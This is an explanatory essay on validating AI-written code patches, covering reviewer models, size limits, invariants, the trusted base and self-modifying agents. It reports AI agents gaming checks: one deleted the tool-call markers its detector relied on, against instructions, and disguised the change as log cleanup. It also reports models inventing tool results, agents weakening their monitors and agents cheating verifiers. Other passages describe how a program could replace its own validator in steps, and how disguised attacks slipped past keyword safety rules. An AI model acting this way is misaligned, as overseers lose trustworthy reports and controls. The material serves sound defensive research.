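The strictest filter raised the success rate almost fivefold, which saves developers a lot of reading. But nearly half of the patches that got through still failed, and only 12 of the 174 bugs had any patch to show. Without the prediction step, only 30% of the patches that the reviewer approved with a plain "yes" were correct. This is useful for deciding what a person should read first, but far too weak for accepting patches automatically. (The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a current model would probably do better.)

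The reviewer with separately written criteria wrongly approved 28% of the bad patches, compared with 64% for a reviewer that instead read the agent's whole record of its work. Cambronero and colleagues suspect that seeing a patch tends to persuade the reviewer that the attempt succeeded. A review of purpose should therefore also start by stating what the declared goals require, before the model sees the patch or the author's explanation.

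They also warn that the model's criteria may be wrong and mislead the reviewer. In one case, the fix requested in a bug report was to omit the decimal point from numbers in a particular situation, but the agent removed it everywhere. The criteria identified the right function but didn't limit the change to that situation, so the reviewer accepted the patch with high confidence.

The same could easily happen with store credit. One model might interpret the goal "settle refund requests" to mean that the customer must receive the full value of the refund, and accept the patch, while another might reject it because it takes the goal to mean that the refund must go back the way the customer paid. Both interpretations fit the goal, so a more capable reviewer wouldn't remove the disagreement. Models that often pressure customers in their own designs may also fail to flag the offer as unusual.

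We can't estimate from Google's figures how often a reviewer would miss a new purpose, because a hidden test can check whether a repair works but not whether it adds a purpose. The study does suggest relying on executable checks wherever they exist. For data races, bugs in which parts of a program interfere with each other's data, a test that reproduced the bug was already available, and adding the model's review to it made patch selection slightly worse.

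A validator can therefore enforce a list of names, and it can enforce a list of powers as far as its analysis can detect them. For purposes, it can identify which patches need judgement. If the old and new programs provably do the same things, including what they show to customers, the patch can't have added a purpose, and nobody needs to review it for one. With the store-credit patch, a customer who paid by card and answers "yes" now receives credit. The validator can show this difference to a person, along with a second model's comments.

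If the person decides that card customers must get money, the developer can declare an invariant that, for every order paid by card, the money sent equals `refunded`. The validator can then reject the store-credit patch, and any variation that gives these customers credit, without another judgement. But a patch that shows an "Are you sure?" prompt five times before sending the money would satisfy the invariant, so someone would have to judge that patch too.

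## What does a size limit achieve, for one patch and for many?

The most common argument for a size limit is that a person who has to judge a patch can read ten changed lines much faster than three hundred. A developer may also want small patches because they are easier to undo, or because a limit reduces the number of different patches a model can write.

### Choosing a unit

The size of a patch depends on what the validator counts. Here are three patches to the original refund function:

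| Patch | Changed lines | Changed characters | Tree edits | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the condition over two lines | 3 | A line break and some spaces | 0 | None |
| Replace ≤ with ≥ | 2 | 2 | 1 node updated | Permits refunds above the payment |
| Add `; close_account(customer)` to the last line | 2 | 25 | 1 statement inserted | Closes the customer's account |

The harmless patch is the largest of the three when measured in lines. A model can also get around a line limit by writing any amount of code as one long line. A character limit prevents this, but it favours short, cryptic names. Counting tree edits avoids the effects of layout, but the validator has to count every node in inserted code, or a whole new function could pass as one insertion. A limit on the number of files keeps a patch from spreading, but a single file may contain most of the program.

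Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, counted tokens, the names, operators and brackets that make up a program's text. They put small faults into 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest repair for each. If C is the faulty function, G the smallest repair and M the model's repair, the excess is

$$E = d(M,C) - d(G,C)$$

where d is the number of tokens to insert, delete or replace, divided by the length of the longer version. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs. Where they reached a majority, the repair they found easier to review was the one with the lower excess in 94.8% of cases. A measure of added branches and nesting agreed with them less often. In ordinary use nobody knows G, so a validator can compute only d(M,C), which is also large when the task really needs a large change.

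### Are small patches better patches?

Data from real projects give some support to the argument about review. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites an analysis in which maintainers merged larger pull requests less often, whichever agent wrote them. But here too, the result depends on how size is measured. In *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026), which covers 31,268 pull requests by agents, the number of files had no significant link with merging, while each additional commit lowered the odds of merging by about 5%. *How Do Agentic AI Systems Address Performance Optimizations?* (2025) found only a weak link between the number of changed lines and how long accepted pull requests took to merge.

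Small patches also make faults easier to trace. Suppose a fault enters in a series of fifty patches and stays in every later version. The developer can test the version in the middle, rule out half of the series, and repeat. This finds the faulty patch in at most six tests. If each patch changed ten lines, the developer has ten lines to read instead of 500. Undoing that patch is easy only if no later patch depends on it.

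Models often write far more than a task needs. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, changing one line fixes the fault, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, including input checks and conversions that no test required. Among the models that always repaired this function, the median number of lines added ranged from 2 to 60, depending on the model. *Refine After Generation* (Luo, Keung and colleagues, 2026) measured successful patches from 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified. All of the systems changed more lines than the developers had, and the median system changed more than twice as many.

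Much of the extra text may be welcome, however. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, examined 7,660 successful patches by 18 models. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers, but 61% of the extra edits were to tests and 13% were documentation. The added tests caught 68.1% of the artificial bugs put into the patched code, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files. If a size limit counts tests, a model can comply most easily by leaving them out, so the developer should give tests a separate limit.

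To find unneeded code, Goel and colleagues undid one block of each patch at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On average, they counted 11% of an agent's code blocks and about 14% of a developer's as unneeded. With extra checks for behaviour that the tests miss, the developers did better than the agents. Of the blocks counted as unneeded that they examined further, 89% changed what the program did, for example by raising an error on a nearby input.

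Goel and colleagues found that a block's size did not help identify blocks that a developer would probably not have written. They looked for blocks outside every function that the developer's own patch had touched. They scored each method by how often it ranked such a block above an ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. Block size scored 0.478, while undoing the block and rerunning the tests scored 0.718.

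Small patches succeed more often, but this is weak evidence for a size limit. In *PATCHEVAL*'s tests of older models, the average success rate was 32.5% for security flaws whose known fix changes one to five lines, and 7.7% for those that need more than 20. Large fixes usually belong to harder problems, and a limit doesn't make those problems easier. A ten-line limit would have excluded the correct fix for all 65 *PATCHEVAL* flaws in the second group, and most of the features that SELF built for Mailspring, where the median was 144 added lines.

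Shortening a patch can break it. Luo and colleagues asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shorten the patches of four repair systems, and each system lost between 29 and 44 of its solved problems. Three specialised methods did worse, and one of them lost 217 of the 333 problems that SWE-agent had solved. Luo and colleagues then trained a small model to shorten patches. It reduced the average patch from more than three times the size of the developers' patches to about the same size, and the number of solved problems stayed the same or rose in almost every setting.

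Asking for a small patch in the first place has less of a downside than rejecting a long one afterwards. When Zhu and colleagues added a request to keep as much of the original code as possible, the average excess fell by a third and the share of successful repairs rose by 2.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found no such benefit when they compared systems with and without an instruction to keep patches small, but those systems also differed in many other ways. If a patch is too long, the validator can therefore ask the model for a shorter one, or send the patch to a person, before rejecting it.

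### How many patches does a limit leave?

Suppose a function has 200 tokens, and a patch may replace any of them with one of 49 alternatives. If the patch replaces exactly k tokens, the number of possible patches is

$$\binom{200}{k}\,49^k$$

In a text of 200 tokens, each with 50 possible values, there are 200 × 49 = 9,800 patches that change exactly one token. For two tokens, there are 19,900 pairs of positions and 49² = 2,401 ways to change each pair, which makes 47,779,900 patches. For three tokens, there are about 155 billion. Without a limit, a patch can produce any of the 50²⁰⁰ texts of the same length, a number with 340 digits.

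Most of these texts don't parse, and a validator has to check only the patch it receives. The count is still useful to a developer who wants to test the declarations in advance. At one second per patch, trying all 9,800 one-token patches takes under three hours and shows exactly which ones pass. Trying every two-token patch would take about a year and a half.

Typed edits, such as those in Synapse, reduce the number of possible patches much further. If a patch may only replace the comparison operator in the refund function with one of the other five, the developer can read all five possible patches.

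But the smallest patches are not the safest. The 9,800 one-token patches include the one that changes `+=` to `=` and lets a customer collect refunds indefinitely.

### One character in Linux and one in xz

In 2003, somebody tried to put a backdoor into Linux with two added lines. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains how it worked. The lines went into `wait4`, a function that programs use to wait for something to happen, and the first of them was:

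```
if ((options == (__WCLONE|__WALL)) && (current->uid = 0))
```

This code would have let any program that called `wait4` with these two options become root, the user who may do anything on the computer. It looks like a check for whether root, whose user number is 0, passed an invalid combination of options. But it uses `= 0`, which in C sets a value to zero, instead of `== 0`, which tests whether the value is zero. The second line, which returned an error code, never ran, because C treats an assignment of zero as false.

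Larry McVoy noticed the change because it had no link to a record of its approval, not because of its size or appearance. It existed only in a secondary copy of the Linux code, and somebody had apparently broken into the server to put it there. When another developer pointed out the assignment, McVoy (2003), in *BK2CVS problem*, replied, "Good eyes, I missed that." A frame condition stating that `wait4` must not change the caller's user number would have excluded the patch.

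The second case concerns XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. As LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* recounts, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the maintainer's trust and the right to change the code, then added a backdoor. Tan also disabled a safeguard that uses Landlock, a Linux feature, to restrict what xz may do while it runs. Before building xz, the build software CMake checks whether the computer supports Landlock. In February 2024, Tan replaced this check with one that tries to compile a short C program.

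The short program had a line containing only a dot. *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (sjw, 2024) showed that the dot prevents the program from ever compiling, so CMake always treats Landlock as unavailable and builds xz without the protection. CMake gives no warning unless the user has explicitly required the sandbox. A contributor to a discussion at Sourceware, which hosts free software projects, explains that this was hard to notice because such a check normally fails to compile on computers that lack the feature.

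The patch would also have passed a grammar check. The dot is an error in C, but the C program is inside quotation marks in a CMake file, where any text is allowed. The commit message described the change as a fix for the Landlock test. Velvindron (2024), in the same mailing-list thread, quotes the later repair, which described the check as "sabotaged". The damage was probably small, because sjw knew of no Linux distribution that built xz with CMake and couldn't reproduce the fault with the usual build system.

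Tan's change to this file added 22 lines and deleted three, so a ten-line limit would have rejected it. But Tan could still have submitted a working version of the check in several small patches and added the dot later. A validator could have caught the dot by building xz on a computer with Landlock and requiring the finished program to use it.

### Short texts with broad permissions

Enmo Safety, a system from Intel, has unusually explicit limits on the size of each change. It combines a language model with a safety prompt and rules that detect harmful requests, and a second model improves the prompt and rules over time. *Enmo Safety* (Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues, 2026) allows one update per round, which must be one of seven operations, such as adding a search pattern, editing a piece of guidance or appending a clause to the prompt. A pattern may have at most 160 characters and an added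 text at most 500. The whole safety prompt must stay under 6,000 characters.

The software also rejects updates containing certain phrases that weaken safety, such as "always comply". It then tests each remaining update on a fixed set of requests. To pass, an update must reduce either unsafe replies or refusals of harmless requests. It may not increase unsafe replies at all, and may increase refusals only within a small allowance.

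In the first experiment, these checks stopped nine of eleven distinct proposals. The length limits stopped only one of the nine, an overlong pattern. Four others contained forbidden phrases, and the other four failed the trial. Both accepted proposals were short clauses meant to reduce needless refusals. Under one of them, the model should not refuse a request on general legal grounds if the request falls outside the listed categories of harm.

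The clauses then acted as permissions. The trials that selected them had measured only Claude Haiku 4.5's replies. On GPT-5.3-Codex, which had proposed the updates, 1.3% of harmful requests succeeded without Enmo Safety and 10.7% succeeded with the updated version. With 150 test items, the difference isn't statistically significant, but it appeared on every set of harmful requests. A later accepted clause included "do not refuse automation requests for copyright/TOS/spam or reputational concerns", which takes up 81 characters, less than a sixth of the limit. Khan and colleagues wouldn't use the clause without human review.

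Enmo Safety showed clauses of this kind only when its keyword rules found nothing suspicious. But simple disguises reduced the share of attacks the rules detected from 38.7% to 0.4%, so nearly all disguised attacks escaped detection and also received the extra permission.

### A cap on what the program can become

Unlike the other limits, the 6,000-character limit on Enmo Safety's prompt applies to the combined result of all updates. A theorem in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) shows why such a limit matters for programs that learn from examples and can also change how they learn.

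Suppose the shop trains a program to flag suspicious refund requests by their amount. The program starts with the label "ordinary" and switches between "ordinary" and "suspicious" at each of a few cut-off amounts. With up to three cut-offs, it can reproduce any labelling of three different amounts, but not every labelling of four. Its capacity, which mathematicians call the VC dimension, is therefore three. A patch that changes `max_cutoffs = 3` to `max_cutoffs = 9` replaces one character and raises the capacity to nine. If the program may use as many cut-offs as it has examples, it can fit any labels, including random ones, so a perfect score on past requests is no evidence that it will label future ones correctly.

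Wang and colleagues prove that a program can still learn reliably after such changes if and only if a single finite cap bounds the capacity of every version it can reach. "Reliably" means that with enough examples the program gets close to the best available error rate, whatever the source of the examples. The condition does not depend on the length of each edit. Even a rule that lets each patch raise the capacity by only one fails to meet it, because a long enough series of patches can exceed any cap.

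Their "Two-Gate" rule accepts a new version only if it stays under the capacity cap and improves clearly enough on validation examples, which the program has not trained on. Let ε be the largest difference between the measured and true error rates of any version under the cap, and τ the improvement the developer requires. The second gate is

$$\hat R(\text{new}) \le \hat R(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon + \tau)$$

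where R̂ is the error rate on the validation examples. Take ε as 2 percentage points and τ as 1. If the old version made errors on 20% of the examples, the new one may make errors on at most 15%. The true rate of the old version is then at least 18% and that of the new one at most 17%, so the new version is better by at least one point. The guarantee holds with a high probability that the developer chooses in advance, and this probability does not fall as the number of accepted patches grows.

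The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The examples are independent draws from one fixed source, and the validation examples are independent of the training examples.
- The loss on each example lies between 0 and 1.
- If the validator estimates capacity, the estimate is never too low.
- The developer fixes the cap, ε and τ before looking at the validation examples.
- Only one aspect of the program changes at a time, such as its structure or its learning procedure.
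- The program runs on an ordinary kind of computer, and the result concerns the number of examples it needs, not the computing time.

The first assumption fails if customers learn which amounts the shop flags and change their requests. Under the second, the guarantee covers an average in which no single mistake can count for more than 1, so a version with fewer errors overall could still make a disastrous mistake. The theorem also doesn't apply to the refund function, which doesn't learn from examples.

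A size limit can provide the capacity cap if it applies to the whole program. If a program has 200 tokens, each chosen from 50 options, there are 50²⁰⁰ possible programs. A set of N programs has a VC dimension of at most log₂ N, so the cap here is 1,128, which is finite but very loose. By a standard calculation, about 157,000 validation examples are enough to measure every such program's error rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% probability that all the measurements are that accurate. A limit on each patch alone gives no such cap, because the program can keep growing.

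### Fifty patches in a row

If the original program P₀ satisfies an invariant, and the validator correctly requires every new version to satisfy it, then the program after n patches, Pₙ, satisfies it for any n. This requires the developer to keep the invariant unchanged and the validator to check the stored data at each switch to a new version.

Size limits do not carry over in this way. If each patch changes at most k lines, the total change has only the bound

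$$\text{size}(P_0,P_n) \le nk$$

so fifty ten-line patches can add 500 lines. Forty-nine of them could build up a new procedure that nothing uses yet, and the fiftieth could replace one call to put it into service. A reviewer who looks only at the last patch sees two changed lines. The validator can prevent this by also measuring the distance from the last version that a person reviewed, and by stopping at 100 changed lines, say, until somebody reviews the total.

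The same problem affects any rule that lets each patch make the program slightly worse. If every patch may slow down refunds by 2%, fifty patches can make them take 2.7 times as long. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the allowances in a series add up, and notes that small edits alone don't make the whole updating process stable.

The chance of at least one validator error grows with the number of patches in a series, just as it does with retries. If each patch has an independent 1% chance of being falsely accepted, the chance of at least one false accept in fifty patches is about 39%.

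### Why recorded violations can only decrease

*ScienceClaw* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for scientific tasks with a test-based guarantee that covers a whole series of updates. The system can revise the written instructions and executable components around its language model, but not the model itself. When the system turns a failed attempt at a task into a success, it proposes an update based on the repair. The update must reproduce the repair on the original task and improve results on separate validation tasks.

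Some requirements are hard constraints, such as consistent units or a calculation that converges. Let Vᵣ be the set of violations of these constraints that the system has recorded on the validation tasks for version r. The system accepts a new version only if

$$V_{r+1} \subseteq V_r$$

This has the same form as the baseline that SELF uses for old lint findings. It also carries over from one patch to the next, so the recorded violations remain a subset of the original ones after any number of updates. For the same reason, ScienceClaw limits a new version's cost both to a fixed percentage above the previous version's cost and to an absolute maximum.

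The guarantee covers only validation tasks that the system has completed. On any other task, a new version may break a constraint that the old one satisfied. In the experiments, the system met the hard constraints on 98.23% of instances, compared with 91.51% for a version that never changed.

Even on the validation tasks, the guarantee covers only the recorded runs. The system runs a new version once on each task that the update affects, and otherwise reuses the old result. But a language model can produce different results from the same input. If a new version breaks a constraint in one run out of ten, the single recorded run has a 90% chance of showing no violation.

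Chance can also make a useless update look like an improvement. Suppose an update affects two validation tasks, and each has a 10% chance of coming out better and a 10% chance of coming out worse by chance alone. A rule requiring more tasks to improve than get worse would accept this update 17% of the time, while a rule requiring both to improve would accept it 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues use a stricter rule of this kind, but such a rule also rejects useful updates more often. An update that improves each task half the time and makes it worse a tenth of the time would pass the first rule 65% of the time and the stricter one only 25% of the time.

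### Using the same tests again

A fixed set of validation tests becomes less informative as a series of patches goes on. Suppose a faulty patch to the refund function breaks an invariant on 5% of orders, and the validator tests 20 random orders. The patch passes with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If it passes and the validator uses the same 20 orders for every later patch, the validator will never find this fault unless a later patch changes the result on one of them. With 20 new orders each time, the chance that ten rounds all miss the fault is about 0.0035%. The validator should also run the old version on the new orders, so that it doesn't attribute an old fault to the latest patch.

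Reusing the same tests also affects which patches survive. Each round keeps the versions that do well on those tests, whether they are better in general or just happen to suit the tests. Later patches build on these versions, so the test results increasingly overstate how good the program is. This can happen even if the model never sees the tests, because the decisions to accept or reject patches reveal information about them. Wei and colleagues warn that neither keeping the tests secret nor correcting statistically for the number of comparisons removes this dependence.

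They recommend fresh validation tasks in every round. Suppose there are T rounds with at most K candidates each, and m new tasks per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, no candidate's true change in error rate exceeds its measured change by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(KT/\delta)}{m}}$$

For fifty rounds with one candidate each, 1,000 tasks per round and δ = 0.05, this margin is about 12 percentage points. A candidate must reduce the measured error rate by more than that before the validator can count it as a real improvement. With 10,000 tasks per round, the margin is just under 4 points, but fifty rounds then use half a million tasks.

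The Two-Gate rule lets the developer reuse one validation set because the rule's margin ε covers every program under the cap, including those not yet proposed. This requires a larger set at the start, and the developer must fix the cap and the thresholds before seeing that set.

For most programs, neither method is practical in full. A developer can still keep the old tests, which show whether an earlier fault has returned, and add some new ones in each round. New tests for the refund function take very little effort, since a computer can generate orders and amounts at random and the declared invariants determine which results are wrong. Scientific tasks take much more effort to replace, because somebody has to find the data and work out what counts as a correct answer.

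## What must stay outside the patch's reach?

Suppose the shop keeps its declared invariants in a file next to the refund function, and a patch makes two small edits. It turns ≤ into ≥ in the refund test, and it replaces the invariant 0 ≤ refunded ≤ paid with `true`. A validator that reads the declarations from the patched files will find nothing wrong. Write 𝓘_P for the invariants stored with the old program and 𝓘_Q for those stored with the new one. The acceptance rule requires

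$$\forall I \in \mathcal{I}_P:\ Q \models I$$

but this validator has checked Q against 𝓘_Q, which the model has just rewritten.

Tests and size limits need the same protection. Two patches can get around the limit on what is editable if patches may edit the file that lists the editable region. The first can add the payment software to the list, and the second can change that software. Each patch stays inside the region that applies at the time.

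A patch must not be able to change the evidence that the checks use, or the checks themselves. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own tools and procedures, but not the language model it runs on. Fixed software picks an earlier version of the agent, lets it modify itself, and tests the result on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 50%.

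In a separate run, the goal was to stop the agent from falsely reporting tool use. When its input was very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and an invented result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything. To detect this, the agent's software put special markers in the log at every real tool call. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had only imitated a call.

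One version of the agent got a perfect score after two modifications. It had removed the code that wrote the markers, although its instructions said to leave them alone, so there was nothing to detect. A comment in the patch describes a switch to a structured log format, which would look like routine cleanup to a reviewer. The agent couldn't see the detector, but it could edit the code that produced the detector's evidence. Agents cheated more often when they could see the detector. In October 2026, OpenAI also reported that some of its agents had weakened the software that monitored them.

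A validator can avoid this problem by collecting the evidence itself. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) let agents rewrite their whole method of proving theorems in the proof-checking language Lean. Software that the agents can't change ignores their reports of success and rechecks each proof against its own copy of the theorem. It also rejects proofs that use `sorry` or `admit`, which tell Lean to accept a claim without proof. The share of 244 held-out problems that the agents solved rose from 12.7% to 45.1%, and they couldn't have achieved this by changing their own reports. For the refund function, the validator should likewise count payments in the payment software's records, not in a log that the refund function writes.

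### The trusted base

The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for the validator's verdict to mean anything.

| Part | What the verdict assumes | A change that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations and tests | The developer approved them | Replace an invariant with `true` |
| Parser | It reads the text as the running software does | Select the wrong language version |
| Verifier | It accepts only valid proofs | Add `assume false` to a file it loads |
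| Compiler | The compiled program does what the source says | Choose a version with a known fault |
| Dependencies | The libraries behave as they did during the checks | Switch to a payment library that pays twice |
| Configuration | The checks are on and the limits are right | Raise the size limit from 10 lines to 10,000 |
| Activation step | The program that runs is the one that passed | Install a different file |

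No patch should be able to change any of these by itself, which is why SELF put Mailspring's build and test infrastructure off limits. A list of forbidden files can miss some of them. For example, the Python testing tool pytest automatically loads files called `conftest.py` from the folders it tests, so a patch that is allowed to create files there can change how the tests run without editing a single test.

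Dependencies are the hardest to protect, because developers often want patches that update a library. The validator can treat such an update as a separate kind of change, with its own review, and then rerun all the checks with the new library.

### When the compiler is wrong

Write protection stops a patch from adding faults to the trusted base, but it doesn't remove the faults already there. The proof for the refund function covers its source code, but the shop runs the compiled code, which could behave differently if the compiler has a bug.

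*Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) studies this gap in virtual machines that run a program and produce a proof that they ran it correctly. Anyone who receives the result can check the proof without repeating the computation, but the proof covers only the compiled program. If the compiler mistranslates the source, the machine produces a valid proof of a computation the developer never wrote.

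Tan and colleagues collected 88 known compiler faults that affect Rust programs, each with a short program that triggers it. 48 of the faults led to wrong output on one machine, and 46 did on another. Existing programs seem to be much safer. The researchers built 13 of them with faulty and repaired versions of the compiler, which gave 552 comparisons. In 447, the two compiled programs were identical byte for byte. In the rest, they had the same code or agreed on every input tried.

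Accidents of this kind are therefore rare, but someone who knows about a compiler fault can sometimes trigger it on purpose. Tan and colleagues show that a patch can be correct in the source but wrong once compiled, so neither careful review of the source nor a proof about it would reveal the problem. They recommend that developers keep track of known faults in their compiler. On one of the two machines, a project's dependencies determine its compiler version, so a patch that seems only to update a library can also change the compiler.

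Tests are useful here even if the developer already has a proof, because the proof covers only the source code and tests can catch errors that the compiler introduces. This works only if the validator tests the same compiled file that the shop will run.

### Can a program protect its own rules?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, argue that if a program can rewrite all of its source, a validator built into it can't enforce an unbreakable rule against patches to itself.

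Their theorem states that if a program can read its own complete source and write a successor, some finite sequence of edits leads from it to any other source text. In the proof, the program stores a text as unused data and repeatedly replaces it with the next one in a list of all possible texts, shortest first. After finitely many steps, the stored text matches the target source, and a final edit makes that text the program. Every version before that edit still works and can still modify itself.

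The code that does the rewriting needs more care, because a program may crash if it overwrites the instructions it is executing. Zhang and colleagues solve this in three steps, which would look like this for the shop:

1. A patch adds a second validator that accepts everything. Nothing uses it yet.
2. Another patch makes the program call the second validator instead of the first.
3. A last patch deletes the first validator.

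Edits can change a safety rule in the source, and the code that enforces it, because both are text like the rest of the program. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unconditional protection requires a boundary the program can't write to, such as separate software, hardware or an institution.

The theorem shows only that such a sequence exists, not that a program is likely to follow it. Zhang and colleagues note that their proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, and that a stricter one would limit which sequences occur. This weakens the result considerably, because in their model the program's current modifier and evaluator completely determine the next version. A program whose modifier always returns the same text will never become anything else. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in the proof by substituting their own modifier and evaluator, so the theorem shows what is possible for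 someone who can already replace those parts.

An internal rule can therefore last indefinitely if every change to the source has to pass the validator, and the validator correctly rejects every patch that changes the validator or the code that calls it. "The validator is unchanged" is then an inductive invariant. In the example, the second patch would fail.

But if the program has full write access to its own files, nothing forces a change to go through the validator. A faulty tool or an agent following a planted instruction can overwrite the file directly. Wrongly accepting a patch to the validator is also more serious than wrongly accepting one to the refund function, because the changed validator may accept every bad patch that follows. The practical advice is therefore sound, even though the theorem doesn't show that the danger is likely. Once the developer removes write access to the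 validator, the theorem no longer applies to it.

### Proof before every change

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, proposed a program that may rewrite any part of its software, including the part that decides on rewrites, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. The machine searches for proofs from axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, its environment and its goal. It makes a change only when it has proved

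$$u(\text{switch now}) > u(\text{keep searching})$$

where u is the success it can expect in the future, such as the sum of all later rewards. The right-hand side includes any better change that the machine might find if it waited. A proof therefore shows that switching now is better than holding out for an alternative, not just that the new version is better than the old.

Only this proof requirement protects the machine's rules. The machine could drop the requirement or change its axioms if it first proved that doing so would increase u. A mistake in u would therefore be as dangerous as a false invariant. If the shop defined success as this year's profit, the machine might prove that it should stop paying refunds.

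Some improvements are easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is making part of the proof search twice as fast, where the machine can show that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks without calculating either exactly. But Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass up some real improvements. It must also pass up those whose proofs would take too long to find.

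For software built around language models, the main obstacle to proving that a change helps is the lack of suitable axioms. Zhang and colleagues point out in the Darwin Gödel Machine paper that a tool that suits one model can confuse another, so giving a coding agent another tool may not help, even if it seems certain to. A proof would have to predict what the model will do with the tool, and nobody has a theory that allows this. The proof for the refund function was easy because it concerned a fixed property of a few lines, not whether the shop would be better off.

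Later systems have replaced the proof with measurements. The Darwin Gödel Machine uses test scores. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) uses a statistical test that accepts changes within a fixed error budget and records a certificate for each one. Sengupta's system may change only a small add-on to the model and the software around it. On 52 programming tasks, the methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another.

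By measuring results, developers can accept useful changes that nobody can prove beneficial, but this also makes the boundary more important. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, removing the markers raised the agent's score, but it would not have helped prove that the agent had improved.

### A fixed controller around editable code

Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Exo*, divide an agent's software into two layers. The agent can edit the upper layer, which contains its prompts, its tools, and the code that decides when and how to improve them. The lower layer keeps a permanent history of the agent's actions, stores passwords and earlier versions of files, and includes a guardian that controls which code runs. The agent edits its code in a sandbox and then asks the guardian to activate it. If π is the current code, π′ the proposed code and s the state of the system, the rule is

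$$\pi_{\text{next}} = \begin{cases}\pi' & \text{if } G(s,\pi') = 1\\ \pi & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where G is the guardian's check.

Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that the history survives any number of replacements. The proof assumes that every operation on protected data goes through the lower layer. An internal rule needs the same condition, but here the agent lacks the write access needed to break it. The researchers warn that their development setup leaves much more writable and doesn't enforce the separation.

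By default, the guardian checks only whether the new code builds. The agent can't avoid this check, but the check establishes very little, since a refund function with ≥ in place of ≤ also builds. Krentsel and colleagues suggest adding trial runs or a review by another model. The lower layer has about 20,000 lines and the initial upper layer about 1,000, so a developer has to trust far more code than the agent can edit.

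The agent could still improve within the boundary. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in everyday applications, it passed 96.9% of the held-out tasks, the same share as a version that couldn't edit itself, but at 61% lower cost.

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a different division for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. It collects conversations in which the assistant did badly and has a coding agent repair the assistant's source code. A fixed control program takes each repair through seven stages, from finding the fault to a final verdict, and the coding agent can't skip a stage or install its own work. Before the verdict, the new version retries the failed tasks in isolated containers.

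In MOSS, the user must approve a new version before a separate program on the host computer starts it. The host program then checks the new version's health every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. Three successful checks in a row confirm the switch. Otherwise, the host program restores the last version known to work. It looks up that version in its own record because the request to switch might be out of date.

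These health checks confirm that the new version is running but don't test whether it behaves well. The coding agent also does the reviewing and scoring, so the fixed program guarantees that these steps happen but not that they are done well. Part of the controller runs inside the container that each accepted version replaces. If a patch could reach that part, it could change how MOSS handles the next patch, though the host program would still control the switch.

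In a trial on four tasks, the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61 after one repair. MOSS had been asked to fix these same tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the assistant got better at anything else. The user's approval was also automatic.

### Letting a model repair the validator

A validator that never changes will keep its faults. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) examined 1,860 tasks for coding agents and found that agents could cheat the automatic verifier in 409 (22%). They then let models repair such verifiers.

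First, their software moves the verifier into a sandbox of its own and copies in only the files that the task is supposed to produce. One model then looks for ways to pass without doing the task, and another patches the verifier or changes which files it receives. The task's instructions stay fixed. A patch to the verifier must pass three tests:

- A reviewer finds that it doesn't remove important checks or change what counts as finishing the task.
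- The new verifier still accepts known honest solutions.
- A model that has seen neither the verifier nor a solution can still solve the task.

In one task, an agent had to repair a function in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. The verifier ran in a separate sandbox, but it received the agent's whole working folder, including test files that could replace the real ones. The task was then changed so that the verifier received only the file the agent was supposed to repair.

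The following results are for attempts by Claude Opus 5 on 102 tasks. A weaker model, GPT-5.6-Luna, had repaired the verifiers.

| Verifier | Ordinary attempts that passed | Cheating succeeded, no hints | Cheating succeeded, known tricks supplied | Cheating succeeded, verifier's code visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Moved to a sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
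| Moved and repaired | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Moving the verifier stopped most of the known tricks but made almost no difference when the attacker could read the verifier's code. Nearly two thirds of attempts by such attackers still succeeded after the repairs. An agent that can't change a verifier can still find its mistakes and submit work that exploits them.

The three tests make repaired verifiers less likely to reject honest work. In a simpler version of the method, which collected attacks first and repaired each verifier only once, 93.8% of ordinary attempts passed when the patches had to meet the three tests and 83.0% when they didn't. However, the verifiers repaired without the tests stopped more attacks.

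### Who may change the declarations?

Declarations sometimes have to change because the developer wants something new. Suppose the shop decides to pay customers up to 500 cents on top of a full refund when a parcel arrives damaged. This would violate the invariant refunded ≤ paid. The model should be able to ask the developer to relax the invariant, but it shouldn't be able to relax it in its patch.

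The developer should make this amendment as a separate change that takes effect before the patch. A reviewer can then judge the new rule separately from the new code, and the validator can check the patch against settled rules. The validator must also check the current program and the stored orders against the amended invariants.

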